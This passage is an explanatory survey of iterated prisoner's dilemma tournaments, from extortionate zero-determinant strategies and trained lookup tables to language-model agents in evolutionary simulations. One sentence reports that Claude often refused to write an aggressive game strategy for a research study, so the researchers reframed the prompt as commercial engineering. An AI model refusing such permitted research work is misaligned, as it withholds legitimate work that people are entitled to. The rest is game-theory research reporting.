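Another version needs no proofs. It cooperates with a small probability *ε*, and otherwise simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. If two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after 1/*ε* runs on average, and both programs cooperate. An opponent that defects with a small probability *d* gains about 2*d* points, but loses about 3*d*(1 − *ε*) because its simulated copy also defects with probability *d*. Defecting therefore doesn't raise its score as long as *ε* is at most one third, the same limit as for generous Tit for Tat.

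FairBot and the simulating program both predict the opponent's move, but neither compares the payoffs of its own options, so neither is a run-time optimizer. FairBot would cooperate even with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 5 points instead of 3.

Theory does not predict which programs people will submit, because almost any division of points can be a program equilibrium as long as both players get more than they could guarantee themselves alone. In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a tournament on LessWrong in which programs could read their opponents' code. Some of the 21 entries were intricate, but the top three ignored the opponent's code and moved at random, with the winner more likely to defect than cooperate. Simulating a random program shows only what it might do. The result suggests that programs written by strangers won't easily reach the cooperative equilibria,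 though a single contest of this size can't show that reading code is useless.

### The Darwin Game

In 2017 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz described the Darwin Game, a contest from a college class that combined coalitions with selection. Programs play in pairs, and in each round both name a number from 0 to 5. If the numbers add up to 5 or less, each program scores its own number, and otherwise neither scores. Two programs can average 2.5 points each by alternating, so that one plays 2 while the other plays 3. Every program starts with 100 copies, and its share of the points in each generation determines its share of the population in the next. The contest runs for 200 generations.

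Some of the students planned a coalition whose programs would recognize one another by their opening moves, share points among themselves and play 3 against everyone else. The rules show how such a coalition grows. An outsider that gives in and plays 2 earns 2 points from a member, which earns 3. If all outsiders give in, they average half a point less than the members and gradually die out. If they refuse and play 3, neither side scores when they meet. Suppose that these outsiders share points with one another, and that members make up a share *c* of the population. The averages are then

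$$\text{member: } 2.5c \qquad \text{outsider: } 2.5(1-c)$$

and whichever group is larger takes over. Slany and Kienreich found the same threshold of one half in the prisoner's dilemma, for groups that cooperate internally and defect against everyone else.

As the outsiders disappear, the members can no longer gain by exploiting them and can grow only at one another's expense. A member that scored 1 per cent more than the others in every generation would grow about sevenfold relative to them over 200 generations. This conflict didn't arise among the Southampton programs, because the same people had written all of them and didn't mind which ones lost. In the Darwin Game, each member belonged to a different person who wanted to win.

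In 2020, the LessWrong user lsusr ran a new version in which programs could read their opponents' code and the current generation number. Several entrants formed a coalition of CloneBots, which shared a block of code that made them cooperate with one another until a late generation. Each could then run its author's own strategy. EarlyBirdMimicBot, by the user Multicore, imitated the CloneBots and won.

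## Extortionate and trained strategies in large fields, 2012 to 2026

The Southampton leader needed helpers to take more than an equal share of the points. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson found strategies that can do this alone while remembering only the last round. Press had been searching by computer for stable pairs of memory-one strategies, but his program kept crashing. He explains in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an online discussion of the paper, that the program relied on a player's strategy affecting that player's own score, and crashed wherever it didn't. Dyson sent him the general mathematics a day after hearing about the problem.

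### Fixing the ratio of the scores

A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round. Press and Dyson proved that some choices of these probabilities force a linear relation between the players' average scores, whatever the opponent does. If X uses such a strategy against Y, then

$$\alpha s_X + \beta s_Y + \gamma = 0$$

where X chooses the constants, within limits. The paper calls these strategies zero-determinant strategies, because a determinant in the proof becomes zero. The extortionate ones enforce

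$$s_X - P = \chi\,(s_Y - P)$$

where *P* is the payoff for mutual defection (1 point) and $\chi$, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. With a factor of 2, whatever Y gains over mutual defection, X gains twice as much. A strategy with this factor, known as Extort-2, can use the following probabilities:

| Last round (X, Y) | Chance that X cooperates next | Change in X's cooperation | X's gain over 1, minus twice Y's |
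|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 8/9 | −1/9 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| X cooperated, Y defected | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 − 8 = −9 |
| X defected, Y cooperated | 1/3 | +1/3 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The third column counts cooperation in the last round as 1 and defection as 0. Each number in it is one eighteenth of the number to its right. Over a long match X's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so the changes in the third column average zero. The numbers in the fourth column must then average zero too, so X's average gain is exactly twice Y's. This holds however Y chooses its moves, so Y can't change this ratio by remembering more rounds or by changing its strategy partway through.

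Working out the long-run averages for particular opponents gives:

| Opponent | Extort-2's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.25 | 1.63 |
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 1 |
| Always Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Another Extort-2 | 1 | 1 |

Extort-2 never averages less than its opponent in the long run. Under the extortion equation, it could fall behind only if both players averaged below 1 point per round, which is impossible because they share at least 2 points in every round. It can lose a short match by a few points. If it opens with cooperation against Always Defect, it finishes 10 points behind on average. Against Tit for Tat, which keeps the two scores equal, it ties at 1 point per round, the lowest possible tie and the only one that satisfies the equation. If that match opens with mutual cooperation, permanent mutual defection sets in after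 about 13 rounds on average.

Tit for Tat is a zero-determinant strategy with an extortion factor of 1. Some other zero-determinant strategies fix the opponent's average score. For example, a player who cooperates with probability 2/3 after mutual cooperation, 0 after being exploited, 2/3 after exploiting the opponent and 1/3 after mutual defection holds every opponent to an average of exactly 2 points. Press and Dyson show that a player can set her opponent's score anywhere from 1 to 3 in this way, but can't set her own.

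### Opponents that adapt

The "evolutionary opponent" in the title of Press and Dyson's paper is a single player who keeps adjusting his strategy to raise his own score. Against a fixed extortioner, he scores highest by always cooperating, and each step toward full cooperation also raises the extortioner's score. Press and Dyson simulated this with an extortion factor of 5. In all ten runs they plot, the adapting player ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59 points a round to the extortioner's 3.94, though they did not prove that this always happens.

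A run-time optimizer with an accurate model of the extortioner would also give in if it took the extortioner's strategy as fixed. Press and Dyson point out that refusing makes sense only for a player who thinks the extortioner might relent. They compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If the extortioner has set her strategy and "gone to lunch", resisting only lowers the resister's own score.

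People sometimes give in to extortion as well. The experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* paired human subjects with computer players. When play lasted long enough and the subjects knew they faced a computer, extortionate programs outscored generous ones, and more than half of the extortioners averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

### Why extortioners do badly under selection

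Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak object in the online discussion that the opponents Press and Dyson consider adapt but don't evolve, since evolution requires a population. A strategy that succeeds in a population meets more and more copies of itself. If each of two extortioners must gain twice as much as the other, neither can gain anything beyond the 1 point for mutual defection.

The biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran a tournament modelled on Axelrod's for a commentary on the paper. Extort-2 won many matches but had a low total score. Another zero-determinant strategy, ZDGTFT-2, won few matches and scored highly. It enforces

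$$s_X - 3 = 2\,(s_Y - 3)$$

so if the opponent falls half a point short of the 3 points for mutual cooperation, ZDGTFT-2 falls a whole point short. This looks like a bad bargain, but two copies of ZDGTFT-2 can satisfy both equations only by earning 3 points each.

Dyson took the results to mean that the strategy with the best outcome is the worst for evolution. That would follow if selection rewarded matches won, but in the simulations described so far it rewards points. Suppose that a population contains only these two strategies. When they meet, the two equations together give Extort-2 about 2.33 points and ZDGTFT-2 about 1.67, so Extort-2 wins every such match. If a share *x* of the population plays Extort-2, the averages are

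$$\text{Extort-2: } \tfrac73-\tfrac43x \qquad \text{ZDGTFT-2: } 3-\tfrac43x$$

The generous strategy scores two thirds of a point more than the extortioners, whatever their shares of the population. Starting from equal shares, the extortioners fall to about 5 per cent after ten rounds of reproduction.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, found that selection favours generous zero-determinant strategies in evolving populations. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, found that zero-determinant strategies are not evolutionarily stable. *The Art of War* summarizes their work as showing that the strategies can still be effective if players can identify an opponent's type and treat their own kind differently. The Southampton programs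 did this with passwords.

Extortioners may still help cooperation get started. In a population of defectors they do as well as everyone else in the long run, so chance can make them common. A lone unconditional cooperator then earns 2.25 points from each extortioner, while extortioners earn only 1 from each other. If the defectors have gone, cooperators spread until they make up about 71 per cent of the population, where both types average 2.79 points. Cooperators could never spread this way against Always Defect, because they score nothing against it.

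When Knight and colleagues added the strategies from Stewart and Plotkin's tournament to Axelrod's second field, ZDGTFT-2 won with 2.834 points a round. Borufsen's k42r came second, generous Tit for Tat third and Tit for Tat fourth. The other zero-determinant strategies finished further down.

### Rules trained against 170 opponents

In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Marc Harper and colleagues used an optimization process to set the details of their strategies, whereas Press and Dyson had derived theirs from equations. They trained lookup tables, finite-state machines, small neural networks and other kinds of rule to score well against more than 170 opponents from the Axelrod library. They then ran a 176-strategy tournament 50,000 times, with matches of 200 rounds and no noise.

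The strategy with the highest average, 2.955 points a round, was a lookup table called EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2. The three 2s stand for the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and the player's own last two moves. The table gives one reply for each of the 64 possible combinations of these six moves. Axelrod's evolved strings of 1987 also had 64 entries, but they covered only the last three rounds, whereas the new table uses the opponent's first two moves throughout the match.

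A record of the opponent's opening moves helps the program tell different kinds of opponent apart. For example, the program can tolerate a defection if the opponent opened with two cooperative moves, but retaliate if the opponent opened with a defection. Trained tables that used opening moves generally did better than those that didn't.

Harper and colleagues trained tables with an evolutionary algorithm. By default, it ran for 500 generations of 40 tables each, and the best ten in each generation survived. They used a particle swarm to train rules that choose moves at random with set probabilities. In this kind of search, many candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far.

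Trained rules took the first eleven places. Some results, with the number of matches won out of 175, were:

| Strategy | Origin | Points a round | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table with 64 entries | Trained | 2.955 | 48 |
| Hidden Markov model with 5 states | Trained | 2.954 | 41 |
| Finite-state machine with 16 states | Trained | 2.952 | 57 |
| Neural network with 5 hidden nodes | Trained | 2.912 | 43 |
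| Memory-one strategy | Trained | 2.901 | 43 |
| Derived Belief Strategy | Designed by people | 2.857 | 32 |

A hidden Markov model is a finite-state machine that chooses its moves and its next state partly at random. Always Defect won about 162 matches and an extortioner with a factor of 4 won about 151, but neither reached the top fifteen by score. Tit for Tat didn't win any of the 50,000 tournaments.

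The trained memory-one strategy shows that careful tuning can matter more than extra memory. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, 52 per cent of the time after being exploited, never after exploiting the opponent and 12 per cent of the time after mutual defection. If it retaliates and the opponent returns to cooperation, it therefore keeps defecting for as long as the opponent cooperates. This simple rule scored higher than every strategy that people had designed, and remembering more than one round added only about 0.05 points a round.

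The highest-scoring rules never defected first. They cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones that had defected against them. Training rules to score points did not produce extortion, perhaps because several training opponents retaliate harshly.

The trained rules had an advantage in this tournament because most of their opponents were programs they had trained against. A field of over 170 makes it harder to win by exploiting one peculiar opponent, as some of Axelrod's evolved strings did. But the results don't show how the rules would do against unfamiliar programs.

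### The Derived Belief Strategy

The Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), which Tsz-Chiu Au and Dana Nau published in 2006, was the best of the strategies designed by people and the winner under noise. It is a run-time optimizer that, like DOWNING in Axelrod's first tournament, estimates how its opponent responds to recent moves and chooses its own move accordingly. DBS initially models its opponent as playing Tit for Tat, whereas DOWNING initially modeled its opponent as unresponsive.

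DBS also tries to distinguish accidental moves from deliberate ones. Once the opponent has responded to a situation in the same way several times, the program treats that response as a rule. If the opponent then breaks the rule once, DBS attributes the move to noise. It revises its model only if the violations continue.

To choose a move, it searches through possible sequences of future moves, five rounds deep in the version that Knight and colleagues used. Suppose that noise has just turned one of DBS's own moves into a defection against Tit for Tat, so it expects a defection in return. In a simplified version of the calculation, the best plans are:

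| First move | Expected points in the next five rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0, 3, 3, 3, 5 | 14 |
| Defect | 1, 0, 3, 3, 5 | 12 |

DBS therefore accepts the retaliation and cooperates, which ends the feud at once. Both plans end with a defection because the search stops at the fifth round, but DBS makes a new plan every round and never reaches that defection. A program that looked only one round ahead would defect every time.

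When Harper and colleagues added a 5 per cent error rate, DBS had the highest average score, at 2.573 points a round. A neural network (2.534) and a finite-state machine (2.515), both trained at the same error rate, came second and third. DBS won at least three quarters of the 50,000 noisy tournaments and never finished below third.

This is stronger evidence for calculation than discountmachine's win in the copying tournament, because the opponents here respond to what DBS does. Harper and colleagues didn't test planning separately from ignoring isolated defections, so it is still unclear how much each contributed to the success. DBS took about six times as long to run as the finite-state machine, which tournament scores don't take into account. With its standard settings, DBS failed to win at a 1 per cent error rate, and without noise it came twelfth.

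### New advice from thousands of tournaments

A strategy's rank depends on the field, the match length and the amount of noise. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) varied all three across about 45,600 tournaments, using random fields of 3 to 195 strategies. Matches had either a fixed number of rounds or a random ending, with or without noise. Their main analysis excluded noisy tournaments with error rates above 10 per cent and random-ending tournaments with more than a 10 per cent chance of stopping each round.

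The best strategy by median rank was different in each type of tournament:

| Tournament | Best median rank | Place of the 16-state machine trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | Hidden Markov model with 5 states | 4th |
| Fixed length with noise | DBS | 2nd |
| Random ending | 16-state machine trained without noise | 2nd |
| Random ending with noise | Raider | 4th |

Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that no single strategy does well everywhere, though a few generalize better than most. The machine in the last column came closest to doing well everywhere. Training at a 5 per cent error rate seems to have made it depend less on exactly how its opponents behave. The last row is based on only 117 tournaments, so its ranking is less certain.

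Axelrod had advised players to be nice, to reciprocate, not to be envious and not to be too clever. Glynatsi and colleagues revise this advice:

- Be nice when matches are long or free of noise.
- Retaliate readily in short matches and be generous when there is noise.
- Be a little envious.
- Be clever.
- Adapt to how cooperative the field is.

The last recommendation comes from the cooperation rates of the winners, which in most types of tournament were close to the average for the field. Tit for Tat matches the average automatically because it copies each opponent's moves, and this may explain its early success. Tit for Two Tats tolerates too many defections to match the average. But a program can't observe games between other players, so it has to match the field one opponent at a time, or its designer has to know the field in advance.

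The case for generosity is less clear. In a regression on all the strategies, those that cooperated more often after being exploited ranked lower in every type of tournament. The effect was smallest in tournaments with noise, where players make mistakes, and more than six times as large in those with random endings. Winners typically forgave exploitation about half the time.

Glynatsi and colleagues measure envy by how closely a strategy's behaviour matches that of an extortionate one, using a method from *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019). The method calculates a player's four cooperation probabilities from its moves and finds their distance from the nearest extortionate strategy. Strategies with smaller distances tended to rank better. But strategies that try to extort every opponent did badly. They can't return to cooperation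 when a strong opponent resists, whereas the winners seem to exploit only weak opponents. Tit for Tat also lies at the edge of the extortionate family, so part of the correlation may reflect reciprocity.

These correlations come from one library of programs. If designers followed the advice, the field would change, and the advice might have to be revised.

### Old and new programs together

In 2025, Knight and colleagues ran a 272-strategy tournament that combined Axelrod's second field with the modern library, so the trained strategies played many programs they had not trained against. They still took eleven of the top sixteen places. The 64-entry lookup table won again, with 2.802 points a round. OmegaTitForTat, from the 2004 competition, came third with 2.786, and DBS came fifteenth.

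The best-placed entrant from Axelrod's tournaments, k42r in sixteenth place, was only 0.067 points a round behind the winner, or about 13 points in a 200-round match. The top programs cooperate with one another, so the ranking depends largely on how many points each one scores against the rest of the field.

With noise, some of the more elaborate programs from 1980 ranked higher. The best of them came fifth in the combined field at a 1 per cent error rate and third at 5 per cent. Knight and colleagues suggest that these programs were too complicated for Axelrod's cooperative field, where their extra routines were seldom needed. In Axelrod's field alone, a 1 per cent error rate lowered average cooperation from 75 to 65 per cent. The new winner cooperated on 61 per cent of its moves and Tit for Tat on 70 per cent.

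Knight and colleagues caution that a test with noise is not entirely fair to the 1980 entrants. Many of them would probably have written error correction if Axelrod had told them to expect errors.

### Playing every small program

Every field so far contained programs that somebody had chosen to write, train or include. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram considered this unscientific, and in *Games between Programs* (2026) he instead tested every program of a given size. He began with finite-state machines that read the opponent's moves. He counted 22 distinct machines with up to two states and 956 with three, and ranked each by its average payoff against all the others.

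In the prisoner's dilemma, the best two-state machine played the same unforgiving rule as GRIM and Friedman's entry in Axelrod's first tournament. It took the lead only after 13 rounds, and Tit for Tat was far down the ranking.

This is partly because, for every machine that rewards cooperation, a complete list contains a mirror image that rewards defection in the same way. Opponents therefore cooperate in half of all rounds, on average, whether they face an unconditional cooperator or an unconditional defector. With Axelrod's payoffs, the cooperator averages 1.5 points and the defector 3. Tit for Tat resumes cooperating whenever its opponent does, but in this field cooperating brings no more cooperation, on average, than defecting would.

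Wolfram also wanted to know whether competition favours complexity. He measured the complexity of a machine's behaviour by how compressible the record of its moves was. In matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the moves match and the other if they differ, three-state machines showed no strong relation between complexity and payoff. He then tried cellular automata, programs that repeatedly update a row of cells based on neighbouring cells. The highest-scoring programs tended to behave more simply, and this tendency seemed stronger in the prisoner's dilemma.

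Additional states helped, though a program with many states can still behave simply. In matching pennies, where payoffs run from −1 to 1, the best two-state machine averaged about 0.15 against the other two-state machines, while the best three-state machine averaged 0.59 against the same opponents. Wolfram then evolved a ten-state machine by random mutation, keeping each change that did not lower its score. It eventually beat every two-state machine by settling into different parts of its program against different opponents. It averaged 0.60 against all 956 three-state machines, most of which it had not played before.

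Extra states helped less in the prisoner's dilemma. His payoffs for this game are penalties, so scores closer to zero are better. Against the two-state machines, the best two-state machine averaged −0.87, the best three-state machine −0.80, the best four-state machine −0.77 and the best evolved ten-state machine −0.73.

When a tournament includes every program of a given kind, the organizer no longer picks individual entrants but still chooses the kind and gives every program equal weight. Nobody would submit most of these machines, and selection would soon make many of them rare. In Axelrod's 1987 runs, reciprocity spread only after several generations of selection. Wolfram evolved single machines and pairs of opponents, but not a whole population in which poor strategies die out, so Tit for Tat ranked low in a field that selection had not yet acted on.

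The size of the machines also limits what the enumeration can show about complexity. Wolfram acknowledges that very small programs have to use much the same rules against every opponent, whereas larger ones can keep a separate response for each. A machine with two or three states can't store a table of 64 replies, let alone model its opponent and run a five-round search. The enumeration therefore leaves out programs like the ones that won the large tournaments.

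## Language-model agents under simulated selection, 2024 to 2026

A language model has no readable rules like those of DOWNING or Tit for Tat, so researchers have to infer how it decides from its moves and the reasons it writes. Since 2024, several groups have placed language models in populations where successful players multiply. Depending on the experiment, players pass on advice, a choice of model, or the instructions in a prompt, which is the text a model receives before it answers.

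### Advice from the survivors

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used a donor game in which 12 agents each start with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the agents meet in pairs. One agent in each pair, the donor, chooses how much to give up, and the other receives twice that amount. Agents alternate between the two roles.

No two agents meet twice, so nobody can repay a donation directly. But the donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave away last time, what that recipient's partner had given before, and so on for up to three rounds back. An agent can therefore profit from a reputation for generosity. If everyone always gives everything, the first round turns a pair's 20 units into 30 and each of the other 11 rounds doubles the total, so agents finish with an average of 30 × 2<sup>11</sup> / 2 = 30,720 units,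 compared with 10 if nobody gives anything.

Each agent writes a one-sentence strategy before play. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive, and six new agents are shown the survivors' strategies and scores and told to turn this advice into their own strategies. A run lasts ten generations, and all its agents use the same model.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average resources rose over the generations. With GPT-4o they fell slightly in all five runs, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash several rises ended in a crash. Two of Claude's five runs also failed to build up cooperation. In those two, the first generation gave away 44 and 47 per cent of its resources on average, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation has to start above some threshold, though five runs is a small sample.

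They also tried letting donors spend some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude agents did this in 0.06 per cent of encounters and finished richer than before, while Gemini agents did it in 14 per cent and finished much poorer.

The strategies became more complicated over time, though not always more useful. One tenth-generation Claude strategy opened with a donation of 62 per cent, weighted the three donations it could see at 76, 19 and 5 per cent, and raised its donations in the last 14 per cent of rounds. Agents never know how many rounds there will be, so the last instruction had no effect, and as in Axelrod's tournaments, a useless extra rule carried no penalty.

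Selection may not be why Claude agents became more generous. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Claude may tend to revise any advice towards generosity, in which case donations would rise even if the survivors were picked at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

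### Twelve strategies in five phases

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) uses the iterated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. Its standard population of 24 agents contains two copies of each of ten hand-written strategies and two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Google. A match has a fixed 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round. Before each move, a language model receives the payoffs, this probability, the match history and the goal of maximizing its total score. It writes a reason and then its move.

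One of the hand-written strategies, Bayesian, is a run-time optimizer. It assigns a probability to each of four possible opponents: Tit for Tat, Grim Trigger (the unforgiving rule called GRIM in the 2004 competition), Always Cooperate and Always Defect. After each move, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, then plays the best reply to the most likely opponent.

The tournament has five phases. In each, all agents play one another, for 276 matches. If strategy *i* has $N_i$ copies and averages $F_i$ points a move, and the strategies still present average $\bar F$, its provisional number of copies in the next phase is

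$$N_i' = N_i\left(\frac{F_i}{\bar F}\right)^2$$

rounded to a whole number. If the total then differs from 24, the program removes copies of the lowest scorer or adds copies of the highest.

If the average is 2.5 points, a strategy with two copies that scores 2.9 gets 2 × 1.16² = 2.69, which rounds to three copies. One that scores 2.7 gets 2.33 and stays at two. By this formula, a strategy that starts with two copies gains one if it scores at least about 12 per cent above the average and loses one if it scores more than about 13 per cent below. With six copies, about 4 per cent above the average is enough to gain one. Rounding therefore makes middling strategies less likely to lose copies early on and makes further growth easier for strategies that have already grown.

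The final populations in the six standard runs were:

| Models | Chance of ending each round | Largest groups | Gemini / OpenAI copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | Win-stay, lose-shift 6, Grim Trigger 5 | 2 / 2 |
| Newer | 10% | Bayesian 7 | 2 / 3 |
| Older | 25% | Tit for Tat 3 | 2 / 2 |
| Newer | 25% | No change from the start | 2 / 2 |
| Newer | 75% | Gemini 16, Suspicious Tit for Tat 8 | 16 / 0 |
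| Newer, with a random player added each phase | 10% | Bayesian 4, generous Tit for Tat 4 | 3 / 2 |

The older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models rarely died out, but they led only in the shortest matches. Gemini ranked fourth to ninth of the twelve strategies in points per move, and OpenAI's model ranked sixth to eighth. In a seventh run with mostly language models, Gemini and Bayesian finished with six copies each, Claude 3 Haiku with five and GPT-4o mini with three.

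The first two runs in the table began with the same hand-written strategies but had different winners. Payne and Alloui-Cros link this to the newer Gemini model, which cooperated with win-stay, lose-shift on 79 per cent of moves, compared with 61 per cent for the older one. The models could have determined which other strategy won, as DOWNING did in 1979. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, match lengths were random, and several strategies made random choices, so luck could also explain the difference.

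When a match has a 75 per cent chance of ending after each move, three matches in four last only one move. Suspicious Tit for Tat, which opens with a defection, therefore plays almost exactly like Always Defect. In this run, Gemini cooperated on 2 per cent of its moves, while GPT-4o mini cooperated on 96 per cent and was eliminated by the third phase. Gemini averaged 2.21 points a move and GPT-4o mini 2.17, but these averages cover different phases. GPT-4o mini's comes only from the first two, when there were still many cooperators, while Gemini's also includes the later phases, when it and Suspicious Tit for Tat earned about 1 point a move from each other.

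Bayesian died out in the same run, although opening with a defection is the best reply to all four of its possible opponents in matches this short. An exact calculation would have made it play much as Gemini did. Bayesian probably ignored match length when calculating its best replies, so its failure, like DOWNING's, came from one particular calculation and is little evidence about calculating in general.

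### Whether the written reasons explain the moves

Payne and Alloui-Cros collected 31,949 reasons that models wrote for their moves, and they argue that a model arrives at its move by writing these reasons. Their best evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less when the match was more likely to end after each round. It cooperated on 85 per cent of moves when the chance of ending was 10 per cent, 77 per cent when it was 25 per cent, and 2 per cent when it was 75 per cent. This was a change in the right direction, because steady cooperation against Tit for Tat beats permanent defection only if the match is more likely than not to continue after each round. A fixed rule such as Tit for Tat would have kept opening with cooperation. GPT-4o mini changed slightly in the wrong direction, cooperating on 88, 87 and 96 per cent of moves as the chance of ending rose.

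Gemini could have done this without calculating anything, by reproducing textbook advice from its training data to defect when a game is played only once. Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that the models faced new opponents and unpredictable match lengths, and that models trained on much the same literature played differently. But the difference in play doesn't rule out recall, because two models can reproduce different advice from the same texts.

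The models' stated reasons are harder to interpret. Two other language models classified a tenth of them. By their count, Gemini mentioned the length of the match 94 per cent of the time and OpenAI's models 76 per cent. The most suggestive case is a mistake Gemini made in the run with the shortest matches. It calculated that a match would last four rounds on average, when the right answer was 1.33, and then cooperated, which it almost never did in that run. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the reasoning shaped the move, but a model already disposed to cooperate could also produce a calculation that supports cooperating. They report no test that would distinguish these explanations, such as correcting the number before the model chooses its move or asking for the move first.

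In the same run, Gemini discussed its opponent's behaviour in only 44 of 147 classified reasons. A simple explanation is that about three quarters of the moves in that run were opening moves, when the opponent hadn't done anything yet. This is simpler than the paper's explanation, which is that Gemini made a strategic decision to ignore its opponent when little time remained.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also adjusted poorly to some opponents. In the long matches it cooperated with Grim Trigger on only 70 per cent of moves, although a single defection ends Grim Trigger's cooperation for good. Gemini responded to game length roughly as a run-time optimizer should, but its model of the other player, if it had one, was often bad.

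### Competing attitudes

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked models to write complete strategies before play, because earlier research had found that models choosing one move at a time could miss patterns as simple as an opponent copying them. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three styles of prompt. ChatGPT-4o then turned all of them into Python code. (Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academics sharing their findings, so the researchers changed the story to commercial engineering.)

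In their Moran process, each of the 12 agents has an attitude and draws a random strategy from that attitude's set for every match of 1,000 rounds. A run ends when all 12 have the same attitude. For ChatGPT-4o with the plainest prompt, the average points a round were:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive and aggressive | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Aggressive and cooperative | 2.09 | 1.55 |
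| Aggressive and neutral | 2.26 | 1.55 |
| Any two cooperative or neutral agents | about 3 | about 3 |

Aggressive agents outscore the others whenever they meet, but they do badly against each other. With four agents of each attitude, the aggressive ones average 2.08 points and the rest 2.47. With eight aggressive agents and two of each other kind, all three attitudes average 1.94, so selection initially favours none of them. Consistent with these averages, aggression took over in 14 per cent of simulation runs from the balanced start, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance, and in 66 per cent of runs from the aggressive majority, compared with 67 per cent.

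In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied the same method to four newer models, with 500 runs for each condition. The noisy runs had a 10 per cent error rate. The table shows how often aggression took over with the plainest prompt, with the two original models for comparison:

| Model | Balanced | Balanced, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
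| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| *Chance alone* | *33%* | *33%* | *67%* | *67%* |

Four models and three prompt styles give 12 combinations. In the balanced population without noise, cooperation won most often in ten of them, and the neutral attitude narrowly led in the other two. Noise helped aggression in all 12. An aggressive majority also made aggressive takeovers more common, but without noise they stayed below aggression's starting share of 67 per cent in every combination, so selection still worked against it. With noise, takeovers exceeded aggression's starting share in three combinations, the same three for both starting populations.

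Noise probably helps aggressive strategies by disrupting cooperation among the others. In the original study, noise cut the score of two cooperative Claude 3.5 Sonnet strategies from 2.99 to 2.07 points a round, though the error rate was high, at one move in ten. The reduced score is below the 2.25 that two error-prone Tit for Tat players average in the long run.

Zúñiga Bolívar warns that prompting a model to criticize and rewrite its own strategy can make aggression more successful. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies took over in 23 per cent of balanced populations, up from 2 per cent. But their average score against each other also rose, from 1.00 to 2.43 points a round, which would have required a good deal of cooperation. The gap in cooperation rates between the cooperative and aggressive sets shrank from 56 percentage points to 16. Much of the apparent success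 of aggression may therefore have come from strategies that were labelled aggressive but often cooperated.

The differences between companies' models also vary from study to study. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of Zúñiga Bolívar's four models, and OpenAI's models cooperated more than Google's in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, but GPT-4o was the least cooperative of the three models in the donor game. Zúñiga Bolívar also had each company's own model code that company's strategies, so differences in coding may account for some of the differences in play.

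### Newer models in larger groups

A later study appears to contradict these results. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, reported in February that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes for the group when agents put individual gain first. Models again wrote strategies in advance, this time for games with up to 256 players and 20 rounds. In the simplest, a public goods game, a player earns

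$$\frac{2n_c}{n} + d$$

a round, where *n* is the number of players, $n_c$ is how many cooperate, and *d* is 1 if the player defects and 0 otherwise. Everyone earns 2 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect, but in a group of more than two, each player does better by defecting.

The newer models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, and the older ones were DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. When all players were told to be exploitative, Claude's strategies defected throughout the public goods game, while DeepSeek's kept the group's earnings fairly high. In a game about harvesting a shared resource, the three newer models came close to the worst possible result unless most players were told to act for the collective. Llama and Mistral did better in that game.

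Some of this difference may come from how closely the models followed instructions. Mistral's exploitative strategies hardly differed from its collective ones, so a group of supposedly exploitative Mistral players still cooperated. Claude's two sets differed sharply in two of the three games. In the harvesting game, only Claude achieved the best possible result at every group size when all its players were collective. A model that follows instructions closely will look worse than Mistral when users ask for exploitative strategies and better when they ask for collective ones.

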